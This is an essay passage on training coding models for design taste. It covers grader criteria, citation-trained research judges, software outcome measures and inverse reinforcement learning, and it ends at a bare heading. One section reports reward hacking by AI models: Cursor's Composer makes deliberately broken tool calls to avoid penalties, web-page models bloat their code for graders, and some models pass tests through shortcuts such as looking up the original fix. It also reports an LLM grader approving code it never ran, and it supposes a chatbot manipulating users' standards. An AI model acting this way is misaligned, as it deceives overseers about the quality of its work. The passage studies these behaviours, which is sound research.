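SWE-RL's standard of taste comes from whoever wrote and merged the repository's original fix. The Qwen team's method gets its standard from engineers' reactions, as interpreted by a language model. GAGAR's developers wrote its standard themselves, as the five criteria and their weights. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor likewise rewarded Composer for brevity and elegance as well as success.

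In GAGAR, the grader still has to decide what counts as a root cause or a necessary edit. It uses what it learned in training, which presumably included a great deal of public code, and it reads the project's existing code to judge consistency. Much of the taste may therefore come from repositories, with the written criteria determining which parts of its knowledge the grader applies.

The criteria don't supply missing context either. If neither the task nor the repository indicates how much traffic to expect, a preference for minimal changes favours one machine for both the chess club and the ticket seller.

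Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much written criteria can capture of people's taste. They compared predictions based on program checks and written criteria with those of a fuller model that also learned directly from people's choices. In programming tasks, mostly about which Stack Overflow answers people preferred, the checks and criteria accounted for 72% to 92% of what the fuller model could predict. This is encouraging for methods like GAGAR, although choosing a helpful answer is different from choosing a structure for a large program.

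The researchers also tested selecting texts by the written criteria. For each of various prompts, including story prompts, three language models wrote 18 candidate texts. The text ranked highest by the fuller model was at about the 70th percentile by the written criteria, but the text ranked highest by the criteria was only at about the 60th percentile by the fuller model. Selecting by the criteria therefore lost more of what the fuller model measured than the reverse. The researchers didn't ask people which of the top-ranked texts were better or train a model on either ranking, so this is only weak evidence that training on written criteria would erode unwritten taste.

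### Learning to please the grader

Any reward used as a proxy for good design can also reward other behavior. When training Cursor's model Composer, Jackson and colleagues discarded examples in which it used a tool incorrectly, so it learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Asking is often good judgement, but the number of edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

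Graders that judge quality by appearance have a similar weakness. When the Qwen team trained models to build web pages using graders that scored only the code and fixed screenshots, the models wrote longer and longer code, which raised their scores. A grader that operated the pages in a browser gave better results and kept code length stable, because its scores depended on what the pages did and adding code no longer helped.

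Models can also game tests. In another of the Qwen team's experiments, a model trained on test results passed an average of 68.8% of attempts across three benchmarks, but 28.6% of all attempts passed using a suspicious shortcut, such as looking up the original fix. After training with a monitor that penalised these shortcuts, the model passed 61.1% of attempts, and only 0.6% of all attempts passed using a shortcut. Passes without a detected shortcut therefore rose from 40.2% to 60.5% of attempts. However, the same monitor counted the shortcuts, so any it couldn't recognise would appear as clean passes.

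A grader may also make mistakes even when no model is being trained to satisfy it. When the Qwen team had a language model evaluate whole programs, it sometimes approved code without running it, repaired the code before grading it, or made excuses for failed tests. Better instructions raised the share of tasks in which it picked the program that did best on tests from 57.9% to 67.4%. A still more detailed set of rules lowered that share to 59.6%, so writing down more criteria doesn't always make a grader more reliable.

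GAGAR guards against some of this. Its grader can run code, has to cite evidence for criticism, and compares attempts side by side, which makes unnecessary additions easier to spot. But it also favors small changes, and the smallest way to add a feature is often to put a few more lines into a function that is already too long. Agents' programs deteriorated this way in SlopCodeBench. The grader might give each such change high marks while the program became harder to extend.

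Running GAGAR and the test-only model on SlopCodeBench would show whether this happens. If GAGAR's programs passed more of the later stages, the model would have learned something about design from its criteria that is useful beyond a single change. If the only difference was smaller edits at each stage, the model would mainly have learned what the grader scores highly.

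## Judgement learned from outcomes by human experts and research models

Most of the rewards that researchers have tried for code quality depend on someone's opinion of the code. A learner could instead get credit for designs that turn out well, even if nobody can say why. People sometimes learn this way. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe neonatal intensive care nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests did. The nurses couldn't at first explain how they knew, but researchers worked out the cues by asking them about particular incidents. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

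### When people can trust their intuition

Daniel Kahneman was known for demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein for studying its successes, particularly among fire commanders. They expected to disagree about when to trust experts but agreed on two conditions for doing so. The environment must be regular enough that cues the expert can observe predict what happens. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A regular environment can still involve luck, as in poker, where good players lose many hands but the best moves win more money in the long run.

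Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt sure of them.

Robin Hogarth drew a similar contrast between "kind" and "wicked" learning environments. In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) describe a kind environment as one with plentiful, accurate feedback that links outcomes to the judgements behind them. In a wicked one, feedback is poor, misleading or missing. Their example is an early twentieth-century New York physician with a reputation for spotting typhoid early. The physician felt patients' tongues, and the predictions of typhoid always came true because the examination itself spread the disease.

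They also describe a manager who hires only applicants with high test scores, and so never learns how the others would have performed. If the new staff get excellent mentors, their success will make the test look better than it is. A software team likewise sees how its chosen design works out, but not how the rejected one would have. If it puts its best engineers on the project, the design may get the credit for their skill.

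### Wrong explanations of one's own choices

The nurses knew that they couldn't explain their judgements, but people can also give wrong explanations without realising it. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements, and instead explain a choice by what seems a plausible cause, as an onlooker would.

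The main criticism is that these experiments asked people about something they couldn't observe. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued in 1978 that each participant experiences only one situation, so they may be unable to see an effect that researchers find by comparing many people. In 2014, Ben Newell and David Shanks added that position may not have been the immediate cause of the shoppers' choices. Shoppers who inspect the stockings from left to right, and keep the latest pair if it seems no worse, will tend to end up with the rightmost pair, but they would be correct to deny choosing it for its position.

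These objections weaken the claim that people can't know their own reasons, but a developer's explanation may still leave out an important influence. For example, a developer might accurately describe how they compared three designs without noticing that they tend to favour whichever one they read about last. Learning from outcomes avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the developer's explanation.

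### Feedback in software design

Programmers get excellent feedback on some of their work. *Kind and Wicked* (2024), a developer's blog post, describes computer science as a kind environment because compilers point out errors immediately. That is true of syntax errors, and good tests give similarly quick feedback on much of a program's behaviour. But the consequences of a design may take months or years to appear, and by then the staff, traffic and requirements have probably changed too. Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, wants engineers to build kind systems. A gradual release that shows within an hour whether a change slows a website would be one example, but it wouldn't show whether the code will be hard to extend next year.

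Big design decisions are also rare. The online chapter *Expertise* asks how many mergers with clear feedback a manager will see in a career. The same question applies to software architects dividing large programs into services. If one way of dividing them works well in 70% of projects and another in 50%, an architect who sees ten projects of each kind has only a 76% chance of seeing the better way succeed more often. With 100 of each, the chance rises above 99%.

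A model that learned from many teams' results could detect differences that no architect would see in one career. But a larger sample reduces only the effect of chance. If richer companies prefer one design, that design will look better than it is, however many projects the model studies. Some outcomes may also be impossible to foresee, such as whether a start-up's traffic will grow tenfold. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

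Researchers have long fitted statistical formulas to outcomes without using anyone's reasons. Kahneman and Klein recount that in 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing such formulas with human judges, mostly clinical psychologists. The formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success more accurately in almost every case, although they used less information. In another study, Lewis Goldberg built 29 formulas, each imitating how one clinician diagnosed patients from personality tests. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians because they applied the same weights every time. Imitation can therefore improve on an expert by removing inconsistency, but it can't correct mistakes the expert makes consistently.

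### A judge trained on citations

Citation counts are a public record of one kind of outcome in science. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used them to train a model to judge research. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact by citations.

The dataset contains 720,341 pairs of papers, drawn from 2.1 million published through 2024 on the preprint server arXiv. The two papers in a pair come from the same narrow field and about the same time, since older papers and papers in crowded fields collect more citations. The paper with more citations is the winner, and it must lead by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total. A paper with 100 citations can therefore be paired with one that has 65, but not with one that has 80. Physics accounts for 83%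 of the pairs.

The judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and picks one of the papers. Its reward is 1 if that paper has more citations and 0 if not. It learns from comparisons between several attempts at the same pair, as coding models do with attempts at the same task. Nobody explains why one paper did better, and the reward doesn't depend on the quality of the judge's reasoning.

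The main judge started as Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion weights. It improved on every test:

| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, main test, after training on computer science only | 1,000 | 69.7% | 76.4% |
| Citations of papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations of biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
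| Peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention in news and social media | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

An answer counts as correct only if the judge picks the right paper twice, with the order reversed the second time. A judge that guesses at random each time would score 25%, and one that always picks the first paper would score zero. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to answer consistently. This was probably important for the smallest model tested, whose score rose from 5.3% to 61.9%.

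Without this training, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test. The judge scored 1.1 points higher, a difference of 11 pairs in 1,000 that could easily be chance, and GPT-5.4 did better on computer science, by 87.5% to 83.5%. Training on citations therefore made a fairly small model about as accurate as a leading one. However, the test papers were old enough that GPT-5.4 might have learned during its own training which of them became influential.

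The papers from 2025 are a better test of foresight. Some appeared between September and December, after the release of the model that Tong and colleagues started from, so its original training data can't have included them. On those 194 pairs, further training raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%.

The tests also use fairly clear cases. In the citation tests on arXiv papers, the winner had at least twice as many citations as the loser. The conference papers came from the top and bottom tenth by review score. Choosing between two good designs may be more like choosing between two papers with similar scores.

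### Using the judge to propose ideas

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge, with 4 billion weights, as a reward model. A second model took a recent, highly cited paper as input and generated several ideas for follow-up research, each with a title and an abstract. The judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. For example, an idea that won three of its four comparisons would receive a reward of 0.75.

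GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro voted on which of two research ideas would get more citations, but nobody carried out the research. The trained 30-billion-parameter model's ideas won against those of its untrained version in 81.5% of cases. When the researchers repeated the training with an ordinary model as the reward model, the resulting model's ideas still won 73.0% of the time, so most of the improvement didn't come from the citation data.

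The three voters together had picked the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time, which the researchers give as a reason to trust them. But that accuracy on finished papers may not carry over to invented abstracts, and a model trained to get high ratings from one language model may learn a style that other language models also rate highly.

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) tested generated ideas against what researchers later published. The idea generators could use only literature from before a cut-off date. Each idea was matched to papers from the next 30 months and scored by those papers' citations and publication venues. A system that looked up relevant literature scored 2.5 times as high as one that didn't, but a language model acting as judge found no significant difference between them. Ideas that the judge considered more novel also tended to score lower (correlation −0.29). The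 method undervalues good ideas that nobody pursued, but it gives reason to doubt language models' judgements.

### Whether citations measure taste

Citations also reflect fame and fashion. Tong and colleagues therefore tested both Qwen3 judges on pairs of papers linked to the same computer scientist, and on pairs about closely related topics. Training still raised the judges' accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points, so fame probably doesn't explain the whole result.

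Fashion's effect on citations is harder to exclude. In one of the paper's examples, the judge predicted that a new optimisation algorithm would get more citations than a method for generating training data, giving as one reason that algorithms stay useful for longer. The argument is sensible and the prediction was right, but the algorithm came from the Qwen team, whose models many researchers use, so its paper already had an audience. *TastyBench*, which tests whether models can predict how quickly papers gather citations, suggests that citations may be a flawed proxy for taste.

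The outcomes are also recent. The researchers counted citations of the 2025 papers in July 2026, when the papers were between about 7 and 19 months old. A paper that was ahead of its time would still look like a failure. The judge has learned to predict which work other researchers will soon notice and use. That is part of scientific taste, but a researcher also needs to recognise important work that most people are ignoring.

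Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that reviewers don't have an idea's future citations when they decide whether it deserves attention. Gong and colleagues instead used the prestige of the journal that published the idea. They turned articles from eight fields into short pitches without methods or results, and trained models to predict which of four tiers the journal belonged to. The accuracy of the best model in each field ranged from 55.0% to 85.5%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

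In management research, the best trained model scored 59.2%, while 11 leading models without this training averaged 31.1%. Journal editors and editorial board members barely agreed on which tier a pitch deserved, and their majority vote scored 41.6% on the pitches where it wasn't tied. The trained model predicted journal prestige better than the experts did, but this doesn't mean it judged the ideas better.

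The trained models' advantage was much smaller when they had to pick which of two pitches came from the better journal. A trained GPT-4.1 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the untrained version and 78.7% for GPT-5.2. Models without this training could already rank ideas fairly well, and much of what they lacked may have been knowledge of where the boundaries between journal tiers lie.

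Those boundaries also change over time. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent management pitches and rated too many of them as exceptional, while one trained on newer articles scored 58.3%. Advice about software probably becomes outdated too, since a design that suited the phones of 2015 may be unnecessary now.

Gong and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning in which the model reasoned before answering. That model scored only 40.3% in management, while every model trained directly on the answers scored at least 55.0%. This fits the idea that some judgement is easier to learn from examples than to put into words. But they tested only one set-up, and Tong and colleagues had success with a judge that reasons.

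Experienced researchers' preferences are another standard. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. Discussing the proposals and keeping only confident judgements raised agreement between researchers from 53% to 68%. Some of the researchers had misread a proposal.

Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from 92 pairs with clear differences in score, for which they estimate human agreement at 77%. Claude Fable 5 did best among the models, at 60%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Some models reach over 80% accuracy when predicting citations. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a model that predicts citations well may not match experienced researchers' judgement of a proposal.

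### Learning one researcher's taste

A single standard for a whole field also ignores differences between good researchers. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to learn the preferences of seven researchers in quantum algorithms. Each researcher made 15 choices between pairs of proposals, and the system then predicted 10 further choices.

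The system first uses hindsight to learn general preferences. A "student" model receives only a proposal, while a "teacher" model is also given later information, such as results and citations. The teacher analyses the student's mistakes and revises the student's written rules. A screening step rejects revisions that reveal the outcome, so the student still has to judge from the proposal alone.

These general preferences predicted the seven researchers' choices with a score of 0.680, where 1 is perfect and more confident choices count for more. Adapting to each researcher raised the score to 0.693, a difference of about one choice out of the 70 predicted. Some researchers made opposite choices between the same proposals, so individual taste exists, but the experiment gives little evidence that 15 comparisons are enough to learn it.

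In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected far more data from fewer people. They had two PhD researchers and three language models each rate 2,000 ideas, then trained a separate reward model on each rater's ratings. The first researcher's reward model ordered pairs of ideas as that researcher did 76.6% of the time, and the second researcher's model matched the first researcher's ordering almost as often, at 74.7%. The second researcher's ordering was matched 80.0% of the time by their own model and 74.6% of the time by the first researcher's model.

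The language models' ratings predicted the people's ratings less well. The reward model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings matched the second researcher on 45.8% of pairs, slightly worse than guessing. The reward models trained on people's ratings and those trained on language models' ratings received different information, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the result is another reason to be cautious about research ideas that only language models have judged.

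Gu and colleagues then trained a small model to propose ideas for each researcher. One person preferred its ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did in 17 of 30. Random choices would produce a combined total of at least 36 out of 60 about 8% of the time, so the evidence is weak.

For software design, the similarity between the two people is more interesting than their differences. If developers' tastes are similarly alike, a model could learn much of their taste without a separate version for each person. But agreement between two people doesn't show that their preferred ideas would work, and neither study followed the ideas to see whether they did.

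### A citation count for software designs

Software has no accepted equivalent of the citation count. A single ranking would also be less useful for designs than for papers, because a design's quality depends on the needs it serves. Running two web servers suits a ticket seller but not a chess club, for example. Any measure would have to compare designs that met similar needs, as Tong and colleagues compared papers from the same field and period.

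**Adoption by other projects** is the closest equivalent. Many projects list the packages they use, so researchers could pair two packages that do the same job, appeared in the same year and use the same programming language. The one that more projects depend on would count as the better one. Like citations, this would favour famous authors and early arrivals. Many projects also use a package without choosing it. In 2016, builds failed across a large number of projects after the author of left-pad, an 11-line JavaScript package that pads text with spaces, withdrew it from a public registry. Many of those projects used left-pad only because another package did.

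Switches between packages would be better evidence. A team that replaces one package with another has used the first and knows of at least one alternative, so researchers know something about the options it had and the result. But people choose packages largely for what the packages do and how easy they are to use, so these choices reveal little about internal design. Most programs, including the chess club's website, aren't meant for other projects to adopt.

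**Survival of code** can be measured in any project with a history, for example as the share of a commit's lines that remain two years later. Cursor already uses a short-term version, training its model partly on whether users keep its edits. However, code can survive because nobody uses it, or because it is so tangled that nobody dares change it. If the club's volunteer leaves and nobody takes over, every line will survive. Good code may also disappear early because its design made it easy to replace.

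Counting only code that the project still runs and that developers have since built on would be more informative. The original structure probably suited the project if developers added five features without rewriting it, but probably didn't if each feature required changes to the same ten files.

**Later repair work** comes closest to what design taste is supposed to reduce. Researchers could count the fixes a design needed and the files each fix changed, and measure how long each took. Agents can now trace many bugs to the commits that introduced them, but a raw count would make popular software look worse, so researchers would also need to know how heavily people used each design. Repositories seldom record how many hours a repair took, and this measure would miss the waste in a design that never fails.

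Models could also learn to game these measures, as they do with tests and graders. A model rewarded when its code survives might write code that people are afraid to touch, and one rewarded for keeping repair work low might avoid ambitious features. Using several measures together would help only if the same trick didn't improve all of them.

Coding agents allow a more controlled comparison. Researchers have already given an agent the same later task twice, starting once from its own code and once from the developers'. To test a rejected design, they could have one agent build it, then have other agents carry out the project's real requests from the next two years on both that version and the original. This would remove the effects of different teams or budgets. However, some requests might make sense only for the original design, and the experiment couldn't reproduce real outages or hosting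 bills. Agents may also cope well with code that people find confusing.

Fan and colleagues' use of hindsight could also be adapted. A teacher model could read a project's later history and correct the rules of a student model given only the code and issues from before the decision. The student might learn, for example, to recommend a load balancer when several issues mention crashes during traffic spikes. Researchers could then test that rule on projects whose later history the teacher had not read.

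## Inferring human values from behaviour

Treating crashes and repairs as bad outcomes assumes that people want few of them. Researchers who want AI systems to act on human values often can't assume they know what people want, and many have tried to infer it from behaviour. Like a repository, behaviour seldom shows which options a person considered, why they chose one, or whether they were later glad they did.

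The main method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. The reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation. Researchers usually assume that people act to maximise their total present and future reward, apart from random mistakes.

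A reward function can be more useful than a copy of the behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives an example from economics, where a similar method developed independently. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the rate has varied too little for anyone to predict the effects of a lower rate from past data. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated what Danish car owners wanted, then simulated their responses to untried taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel could increase revenue, reduce pollution and make most citizens better off.

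IRL also works on a large scale. According to Rawat and Rust, the largest published application estimated travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and recommended routes that were 16% to 24% better on a measure of overall quality.

### Many goals for the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described every reward function for which a given behaviour is the best possible. The main difficulty, which they called degeneracy, is that there are usually a great many such functions. One of them is zero everywhere, which makes all actions equally good. They suggested picking the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen reward is the observed person's own.

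Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change which action is best. Other differences matter as soon as circumstances change. Suppose a member of a chess club can walk to the club through a park in 10 minutes or along the main road in 15. One account is that the member dislikes walking and loses a point for each minute, so the park scores −10 and the road −15. A second account also adds 4 points for entering the park by the near gate and subtracts 4 for leaving by the far gate. The park still scores −10, so both accounts predict that the member will walk through the park.

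One evening the near gate is locked. Under the first account, the member takes the main road. Under the second, each push at the gate takes a minute but still earns 4 points, so the member would keep pushing all night, and so would a robot that had learned the second reward.

The general form of this change to a reward r is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where s is the situation, a the action and s′ the situation that follows. Φ gives any number at all to each situation, E stands for the average over what might happen next, and β is the weight of a reward one step in the future. In the example, Φ is 4 inside the park and 0 elsewhere, and β is 1.

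*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a proof that, for a standard model of a noisy chooser, rewards that differ in this way produce exactly the same behaviour, so no amount of data from one environment can tell them apart. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous situations and actions. It also allows for a second ambiguity, since the rewards can take any value in situations the person never gets into. A record of ordinary evenings at the club therefore doesn't show what its members would want in a fire.

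The number of options matters too. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a player who responds to another player's strategy. If that player has three possible actions, the frequencies of those actions determine only two differences in reward, too few to recover separate weights for five features of the game. The paper's goal is therefore to find a reward that predicts roughly the same responses as the true one. Even this can be impossible if all the data come from one fixed pair of strategies.

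It helps to observe the same person in other environments. Seeing what the member does when the gate is locked would rule out the second account. In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that observing a person in a wide enough range of environments can narrow the possible accounts of their values to ones that differ only in harmless ways, such as doubling every value. But their result requires the person to act optimally in every environment.

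### Separating goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that requirement. They assume that behaviour comes from a goal and a way of pursuing it. A planner p, which includes all of the person's skill, habits and biases, turns a reward function R into behaviour π, so p(R) = π. An observer can see π but not p or R.

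They then make the observer's job as easy as possible by assuming that the observer knows everything about the environment and what the person would do in every situation. More data of this kind would not help, because the observer can already predict everything the person will do.

Suppose the chess club's treasurer can buy hosting for $10, $30 or $50 a month, and always takes the cheapest plan on offer. At least four accounts fit:

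| The treasurer's goal | How the treasurer pursues it | Plan bought | What a helper with this goal would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend as little as possible | Picks the best option | $10 | $10 |
| Spend as much as possible | Always picks the worst option | $10 | $50 |
| None | Takes the cheapest plan out of habit | $10 | Any |
| Make exactly the choices the treasurer makes | Picks the best option | $10 | $10 |

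The first two treasurers act identically in every situation. If the first has planner p and goal R, the second has the opposite goal, −R, and the planner −p, which treats any goal as p would treat its opposite, so −p(−R) = p(R). If a $5 plan becomes available, both will switch to it. Asking them what they want doesn't distinguish them either. The second treasurer would get more spending by admitting to wanting it, but always fails, and so will answer "I want to save money".

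Any goal is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner might ignore goals altogether, as in the third row. The proof takes one line. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this result with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. They also use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly the ambiguity could mislead a helper. Whatever the helper does, its shortfall under some possible goal would be at least half the worst possible shortfall.

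Most people would reject the last three accounts as contrived, and scientists often deal with contrived explanations by preferring the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a full account of a person's goal and planner can calculate the person's behaviour from it. So no account can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour alone.
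2. The accounts in the third and fourth rows are close to this minimum, because each adds only a few instructions to a description of the behaviour.
3. An account that people would find reasonable must also contain information about which actions were mistakes, and how serious they were. It is therefore longer.

The example of the treasurer who always buys the cheapest plan is too simple to show the third step, but real people make complicated mistakes. In one experiment the paper cites, irrelevant digits from participants' social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of a shopper would need to include all such effects. Suppose describing everything a person does takes 1,000 bits, describing it as pure habit takes 1,010, and describing it as a sensible goal pursued with human weaknesses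 takes 1,200. A learner that prefers short programs will then explain the behaviour as habit rather than as the pursuit of a goal.

The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples and with the failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple rule for separating goals from errors. They acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language, and that for any account, someone could design a language in which that account is the shortest. They can only argue that reasonable languages won't do this.

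The problem of the opposite goal doesn't depend on the third step. Every reasonable account of a person's behaviour has an opposite that needs at most a few more instructions. It may need none, because a program that searches for the worst option is no longer than one that searches for the best. Confusing the two is the most dangerous mistake for a helper, since the helper would then work directly against what the person wants.

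### Assumptions that restore inference

People infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that a machine would need such assumptions built in. They call these assumptions normative, because observation alone can't supply them.

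A fairly weak assumption would rule out the second treasurer. If people do better than chance at getting what they want, someone who reliably buys the cheapest plan doesn't want to spend more. The usual model in IRL makes the stronger assumption that people choose better options more often and otherwise make random mistakes. This model was good enough to improve Google Maps routes. Drivers mostly know where they are going and roughly how long each route takes, so the assumption is close to true for them.

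Inferring values by treating all mistakes as random fails when the mistakes are systematic. Suppose a volunteer can make a quick repair to the club's website, worth 6 points and finished today, or a proper one, worth 10 points and finished tomorrow. The volunteer is impatient and divides each reward by one plus the delay in days. Today the quick repair is worth 6 and the proper one 10/2 = 5, so the volunteer makes the quick repair. When planning ten days ahead, the volunteer values them at 6/11 ≈ 0.55 and 10/12 ≈ 0.83, and so plans to make the proper repair. If the volunteer favours each repair about half the time, a learner that models all mistakes as random may infer that the two are equally good.

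Owain Evans and colleagues built this kind of impatience into the planner, along with short-sighted planning, and inferred people's biases and preferences together. Their method can explain both of the volunteer's choices with one set of values. But a helper still has to decide whether to support the plan or the impulse. Most people would say the plan shows what the volunteer really wants, but that is another normative assumption.

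A good fit to someone's behaviour is no evidence that a model's assumption about their mistakes is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the standard noisy model can explain any behaviour in which the person takes each available action at least some of the time. If the person doesn't choose as the model assumes, the method still gives a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's own.

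The theorem concerns behaviour alone, so evidence about a person's brain, childhood and bodily needs can narrow the possibilities. If neuroscientists found that a treasurer's brain worked out the most expensive option and then suppressed it, the second account would look less contrived. Someone would still have to decide which part of the brain's activity to call the goal.

### When the menu changes the choice

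Missing alternatives, the first gap in repositories, can also mislead a robot about what people value, as in Freedman and colleagues' peanut shopper example. The mistake is worse when the choice is more important. Someone who never sees a doctor because the nearest clinic is two hours away may look indifferent to their health. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that a learned reward can reflect people's constraints and beliefs as well as their preferences when the data omit relevant circumstances.

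Even a complete list of options may not be enough. The economist Amartya Sen, in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), imagined a guest who takes an apple from a fruit basket if two are left, but politely takes nothing if only one is left. No fixed pair of utilities for "apple" and "nothing" can explain both choices, yet the guest hasn't made a mistake.

Sen also described cases where the menu itself gives the chooser information. Someone may accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but go home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the offer of cocaine reveals something about the acquaintance.

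The guest's choices are consistent again if we describe the options more fully, so that "taking the last apple" and "taking one of several apples" are different options with different utilities. But the observer then has to know which features of the menu matter. If any change to the menu made every option a new one, the observer could learn nothing from one choice about the next. Treating the last apple as special while ignoring the colour of the basket requires some understanding of politeness, which is part of what the observer was trying to learn.

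Menu effects also occur in software. A team may choose a plain design over an elaborate one partly because proposing the elaborate one would look like showing off. But a website's traffic and costs don't depend on which other designs the team turned down, so the results of a design are usually easier to interpret than a guest's manners.

### What a room reveals about its owner

A repository mostly preserves results, and people's surroundings do too. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, by Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), uses such results to infer what people want without watching them act. In one example, a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the way, and nobody has told it to protect the vase. But people have been walking around the room for some time, and if they hadn't cared about the vase, it would probably be broken by now.

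The method considers the possible pasts that could have led to the present room. For each candidate reward function, it calculates how likely people with that reward would have been to leave the room as it is:

P(room | R) = Σ P(past | R), where the sum runs over every past that ends with this room.

Suppose a vase is still intact after people have crossed the room 60 times. If careless people have a 5% chance of breaking it on each crossing, it would survive with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, whereas if careful people have a 0.1% chance, it would survive with probability of about 94%. The intact vase is therefore about 20 times as likely if people are careful. But it is almost no evidence of whether they are careful if someone put it there a minute ago, or if it is in a far corner that nobody ever passes.

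The method depends on knowing how the world works and what people could have done. Shah and colleagues tested it in small simulated worlds, where they could supply this knowledge. In a real house, a broken window might mean that the owners don't mind the draught or that they can't afford to fix it. A robot that knew nothing about their finances could easily infer a preference they don't have.

It also needs an assumption about mistakes. If the owners always failed at what they wanted, an intact vase would suggest that they had been trying to break it.

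### Regret and changes of mind

Later regret seems to be the closest thing to a record of consequences. If a club's treasurer buys the cheapest plan and wishes a month later that the club had paid for a better one, the treasurer has judged the choice by their own standards. A helper that learned only from purchases would miss that judgment.

But regret has several possible causes. The treasurer may have wanted reliability all along and misjudged the plan. Or they may have wanted to save money, made a reasonable bet and been unlucky. Hindsight would then make the bet look worse than it was, as it does in postmortems. They may also have come to care more about reliability since then, in which case the purchase fit their priorities when they made it. The purchase misrepresented what the treasurer wanted at the time only in the first case.

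A change of mind likewise may or may not correct a mistake. The economist Maurice Allais posed a well-known puzzle with two choices. In the first, people choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, they choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

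These answers conflict under standard decision theory. If u is the value of each amount, the first answer requires 0.11·u(1) to be greater than 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0), and the second requires the opposite. An observer could say that people reason badly about small probabilities, or that they reason well and place a special value on certainty. Only the first explanation treats the answers as a mistake, and the two would lead a helper to give different advice.

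Asking people to think again doesn't reliably settle what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann describe experiments in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which answers were rational. When the experimenters argued for one side, some participants reversed their earlier judgement. Such an argument may help someone see what they wanted all along, or it may simply persuade them. People's reports of their own values can also change with the order of the questions.

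Using regret as a reward for AI systems would add another problem, because a system could reduce regret by changing people's standards instead of serving them better. For example, a hosting company's chatbot could convince the treasurer that crashes are acceptable for a small club. Another kind of manipulation steers people into situations where they choose badly by their own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an observer who could separate people's goals from their planners could detect this kind, but behaviour isn't enough to separate the two.

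### Teaching a model reasons as well as behaviour

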